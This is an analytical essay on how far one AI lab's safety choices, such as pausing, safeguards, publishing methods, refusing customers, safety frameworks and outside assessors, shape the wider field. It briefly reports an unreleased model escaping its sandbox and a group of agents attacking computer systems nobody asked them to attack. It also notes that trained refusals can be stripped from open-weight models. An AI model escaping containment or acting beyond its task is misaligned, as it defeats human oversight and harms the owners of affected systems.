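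The record so far favours Hanson, who doubted that private insights would put one project far ahead of the rest. No lab has gained such a lead, and most of the important methods have spread. But people did most of the research for nearly all of that time, so there is still little evidence about what happens once AI improves itself, which is the question that matters most to Yudkowsky. Hanson could fairly answer that each year of close competition makes a sudden local lead less likely, because more labs will have capable AI when self-improvement takes off.

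Hanson and Yudkowsky could both turn out to be partly right. A two-month lead now amounts to 2.5 points on Epoch AI's index. If progress became ten times as fast and the lag stayed at two months, the lead would grow to 25 points, as much as the best models now gain in 20 months. Everyone else would still soon reach the leader's earlier level, as Hanson argued, but the leader would be far ahead by then, as Yudkowsky argued.

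## What one lab's safety choices can change

A lab with a lead of a few weeks or months can't decide alone what the whole field does, but it can still have some influence. Its leverage is the difference between what the field does after its decision and what the field would have done anyway. If Alder refuses to build a model that Birch finishes a month later, Alder has delayed that model by a month. A small team at Alder could change the whole field by publishing a safety test that nobody else would have designed, if every other lab adopts it.

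A lab can slow down or withhold a model, add safeguards to its own models, publish its safety methods, or refuse a use or a customer. The effect of each choice depends on how easily advances spread:

| Choice | If most advances spread quickly | If most advances stay inside |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down or withholding a model | Rivals soon reach the same level, though they lose a source of ideas | The field waits until a rival gets there by itself |
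| Adding safeguards to its own models | People who want to misuse AI soon have another model to turn to | The safeguards cover the only model with the ability |
| Publishing safety methods | Other labs can easily adopt them, along with anything in them that improves capability | Few labs have the know-how to use them |
| Refusing a use or customer | The customer buys a similar model elsewhere | The customer has to accept a weaker model or the lab's terms |

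Publishing is the only choice that clearly works better when knowledge spreads easily. A cautious lab would have the most influence if its safety methods spread and its other methods didn't, but the two are hard to separate. For example, in 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly to make it do what people want. OpenAI later used this method to turn GPT-3 into a helpful assistant, and the method became a standard part of building commercial chatbots.

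Fear of helping rivals also limits what labs publish about safety. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could accelerate other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the evidence behind them.

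### Safeguards and the least protected model

Someone who wants to misuse AI needs only one model that is capable enough and poorly protected. Suppose Alder's model gains a dangerous skill in January, Birch's in April and an open-weight model in September. If only Alder has good safeguards, they delay misuse by three months. If Birch has them too, the delay is eight months. The same safeguards at Alder therefore achieve much more when Birch matches them.

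A developer can't rely on its safeguards once it releases a model's weights, even if it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Account bans and filters run on the developer's computers, so they don't affect people who run the model elsewhere. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but further training can weaken them, sometimes by accident, and a determined user can usually remove them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data tends to last longer, although someone who has the material may be able to teach it to the model later. Safeguards generally carry over to derived models much less reliably than abilities do. This includes models made by distillation, because a rival can train its own model on the original's useful answers and discard the refusals.

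### How long a pause delays the field

Suppose every lab gains one level of capability a month. The leader is at level 10 and the next lab, three months behind, is at level 7. The leader then pauses for six months:

| Month | Leader without the pause | Leader with the pause | Next lab | Best model with the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 16 | 10 | 13 | 13 |
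| 9 | 19 | 13 | 16 | 16 |

After three months the next lab draws level, and the frontier starts moving again. From then on, the best model is three months behind where it would have been. The leader has gone from three months ahead to three months behind. In general, the delay is at most

min(P, L)

where P is the length of the pause and L is the leader's lead. A pause of a year would also delay the frontier by at most three months. A two-month pause would delay it by two, and the leader would stay in front.

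The delay could be shorter, since the next lab may have a better model that it hasn't released, or may hire some of the leader's researchers during the pause. It could also be longer than the formula allows if the next lab gets many of its ideas from the leader, because it would have nothing left to copy once it caught up. If it gained only 0.4 levels a month from then on, the best model after six months would be at level 11.2, nearly five months behind schedule. Such a slowdown is less likely among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which all do a great deal of their own research.

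If several labs pause together, L becomes their lead over the best lab outside the group. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). On those figures, a year-long pause would delay the frontier by a few months at most if one American lab paused, and could delay it by 6 to 12 months if all of them did.

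### Replaceability

According to the replaceability argument, one lab achieves little by stopping because others will reach the same capabilities soon after. Anthropic has used this argument. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone while competitors kept going.

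The argument that rivals would soon do whatever a lab declined to do also applies to the lab's beneficial work. If it holds for Anthropic, rivals would soon do most of what Anthropic does at the frontier anyway, and its presence there would matter little. A lab that uses this argument to justify continuing its frontier work needs some other reason to think that work makes a difference.

A common reply is that even a short delay has value. This is most convincing when people know what to do with the time, since a few months help much less with a problem nobody knows how to solve. For example, Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, to selected companies and maintainers of important software so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Open models were several months behind at hacking, so the defenders had some time to make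 these fixes.

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that extra time would have helped little in 2023, because models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers now need to study. He believes that slowing down today could greatly reduce the risk if it gained even a year or two for alignment work. A lab with a three-month lead could gain at most three months by pausing alone, so his argument supports a joint slowdown much better than a pause by one company.

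A leading lab can also use its lead to work on safety. If it is three months ahead, it can stop making its models more capable for three months, test and fix them, and still be level with its nearest rival. But it can use each lead only once, and it has to know how large the lead is. If the top American labs were at most two months apart in early 2026, as the AI Futures Project estimated, the leader may have had almost no time for such a pause.

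Amodei puts more weight on the idea that practices, like capabilities, spread between labs, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When new recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Amodei concedes that a leading lab has more of this influence but also speeds up the whole field.

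Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety. He considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low to make this worthwhile. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a lab can influence others from second place. This is a serious problem for the strategy, because if a lab gets most of the influence without leading, the extra acceleration that comes with being first is hard to justify.

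### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the second half of 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI later said that it had paused the training and evaluation of its strongest models in September, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

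On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. Yicai reported that Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, though we can't tell from that number how many were serious. Labs can evidently use a delay for safety and security work.

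By the formula above, Anthropic's delay can hold back the frontier by six weeks only if Anthropic was at least six weeks ahead. The delay may still hurt Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay now loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then. Investors didn't seem worried, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, although share prices move for many reasons.

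Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for research on better models for 14 days after training it. The wait is meant to slow the feedback loop in which a lab's AI speeds up the lab's research. It would have shortened the head start that Anthropic's staff had with Mythos Preview by about a seventh. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days plainly inadequate and supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would add only 12 weeks in total.

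One lab's failure seems to have influenced the other's decision. One of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down was an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He argued that every frontier lab should act as if this had happened to it. News of an accident can therefore be a useful spillover, and a lab that reports its accidents openly may do more for its rivals' safety than one that publishes another method.

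### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the government lifted the order after Anthropic added more safeguards. Some American organizations got Mythos 5 back after the government approved this on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to the Free Press Journal. For most customers, the effect was the same as if Anthropic had chosen to withhold its best models for 19 days.

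OpenAI had a new model ready. METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, two weeks into the withdrawal. Training a frontier model takes months, so OpenAI can't have built it in response. OpenAI also limited the initial release at the government's request, so for a time the government was holding back both companies. Still, the episode suggests that when a leading product disappears, customers may not wait long for a new one from a rival. It provides little evidence about research, since the order restricted access to two finished models and did not require Anthropic to stop training new ones.

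Withdrawing a model also affects labs that train on its outputs. If Anthropic is right about Alibaba's use of Claude, taking the best models offline may have deprived Alibaba of useful training data for nearly three weeks. Withholding a model may therefore slow distant followers more than the lab's nearest rival.

### Military work after Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what can happen when one lab refuses to allow certain uses of its model. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. The government cut Anthropic off and designated it a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified work. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

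Anthropic's refusal therefore did almost nothing to keep frontier AI from the military, but it may have affected the terms. OpenAI said its agreement ruled out the same two uses, and it added more explicit wording about surveillance a few days later, after public criticism. Few people would have examined the wording without the dispute. Outsiders can't see how the military uses the models, so they can't tell whether OpenAI's limits are as strict in practice as Anthropic's would have been.

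The refusal hurt Anthropic, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. But the refusal also brought in customers, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend. Seeing the public reward a refusal could make other labs more willing to refuse something themselves, though the designation could deter them.

### How safety frameworks spread

In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that set out which dangerous abilities it would test for and which safeguards it would need before going further. Other developers published similar frameworks over the next year and a half:

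| Developer | First framework | Months after Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 17 |
| xAI (draft) | February 2025 | 17 |

Most of the labs' safety frameworks describe tests for dangerous abilities, security for the model's weights, and conditions for holding back a model. METR maintains a comparison of the frameworks' shared elements, which it updated in December 2025.

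It is hard to tell how much of this Anthropic caused because, as with capabilities, following another lab doesn't prove copying it. METR had helped to develop the idea, and the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. OpenAI was probably working on its framework before it saw Anthropic's. The cluster in February 2025 is easier to explain, because 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris that February. Anthropic's policy gave governments and other companies a working example, which probably made the promise come sooner, but the deadline was also a large part of why the frameworks appeared when they did.

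Labs have since loosened some of their commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Google DeepMind has also said that whether it adopts some measures may depend on what others do. Anthropic went further in February 2026 by removing the promise that had most distinguished its policy. Several labs have therefore adopted the replaceability argument along with the frameworks.

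The practice of publishing a safety framework has lasted longer than the frameworks' contents. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish one, so a company can no longer stop just because a rival does. If Anthropic's example made that law easier to write, the law may be the example's most lasting effect.

### Outside assessors

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside assessors ongoing access to Anthropic's systems, similar to what employees have. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September, the weekend Amodei's essay appeared. The two companies then made these arrangements:

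| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Assessors | METR, with employee-like access; others with less | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Scope | Broad assessments of risk | Agreed topics for each assessor |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

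Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company uses this arrangement because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of that information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Outside assessors can see it and publish their conclusions without giving all of it to rivals. The aim is for safety findings to spread to other organizations while the methods stay inside the lab. The large redactions in METR's report on Anthropic indicate how difficult this is.

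Under OpenAI's terms, a team of six from Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to undermine the people overseeing them. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, and METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

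NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed it and praised the choice of assessors, but agreed that it fell short of the pledge. OpenAI's chief executive endorsed the idea almost immediately, but the company adopted a weaker version two months later. Practices can weaken as they spread, and a count of the labs that have adopted them would not show this.

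Anthropic can't take all the credit here either. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each given METR access to their most capable internal models for the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. OpenAI presented its new programme as a way to meet its commitments to the White House and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

The assessors have also pressed for deeper access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release come too late, because a model could already have caused harm while the company was using it internally. The timing also affects leverage, because a lab that learns of a problem just before release will be under pressure to release the model anyway if rivals are only a few months behind.

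### Joint commitments

When labs make a commitment together, none of them falls behind the others by keeping it. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with outside auditors or evaluators. In December, the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. SpaceX now owns xAI, so the list covers the leading American developers and the company that makes most of their chips.

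These commitments concern how labs check their work and do not limit how fast they develop AI. They could improve safety at all six companies, but they won't delay frontier progress unless an auditor finds something that makes a company stop. Companies have also interpreted earlier commitments very differently. Eight companies joined seven others in making voluntary commitments on AI safety (White House, 2023), and Apple joined later. When researchers scored all 16 companies on public evidence up to the end of 2024, OpenAI got 83 percent and Apple 13 percent. The scores partly measure openness, since a company that kept a promise without publishing evidence would get no credit.

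A joint slowdown would be much harder to arrange. Amodei says some ways of coordinating the pace of development raise legal problems and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The labs would also have to agree on what to limit. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to get all the frontier developers to agree.

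In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the companies set the pace at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. The objection has some force, because the leader keeps its place if everyone slows down equally but may lose it by pausing alone. But this also explains why a company might sincerely want to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. A legal limit would address both concerns if the government enforced it equally and someone other than the leading lab designed it.

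### Staff who can leave

Labs depend on a small number of researchers whom rivals would gladly hire, which gives those researchers influence over their employers. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to donate a further $25 million to a political group that backs the AI industry, after some researchers publicly criticized the group. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged the internal debate but attributed the company's positions to how quickly its technology was advancing.

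Staff pressure can work across several labs at once. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition to pace frontier AI development. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, several colleagues who stayed endorsed his criticism. Executives who argue that a rival would do the same thing anyway are less persuasive when the rival's staff are making the same demand.

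A researcher's threat to leave is stronger when they would take more useful knowledge to a competitor. The job changes that make it hard for a lab to keep its lead therefore also give its researchers more influence. If AI takes over more of the research, labs will need fewer people and may listen to them less. Researchers' influence already has limits. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi interpreted as a sign of how much dissent the company would tolerate.

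Leaving can also reduce the pressure on a less careful lab. Suppose 10 percent of the researchers at Alder and Birch would object strongly to an unsafe release. If Alder's objectors all move to Birch, Birch becomes more cautious, but nobody at Alder is left to object. Alder might change its policies to win such people back, as Amodei's account of recruitment would predict, or it might hire people who wouldn't object. A researcher who cares mainly about the whole field may therefore do more good by staying at the less careful lab, if its managers still have to listen.
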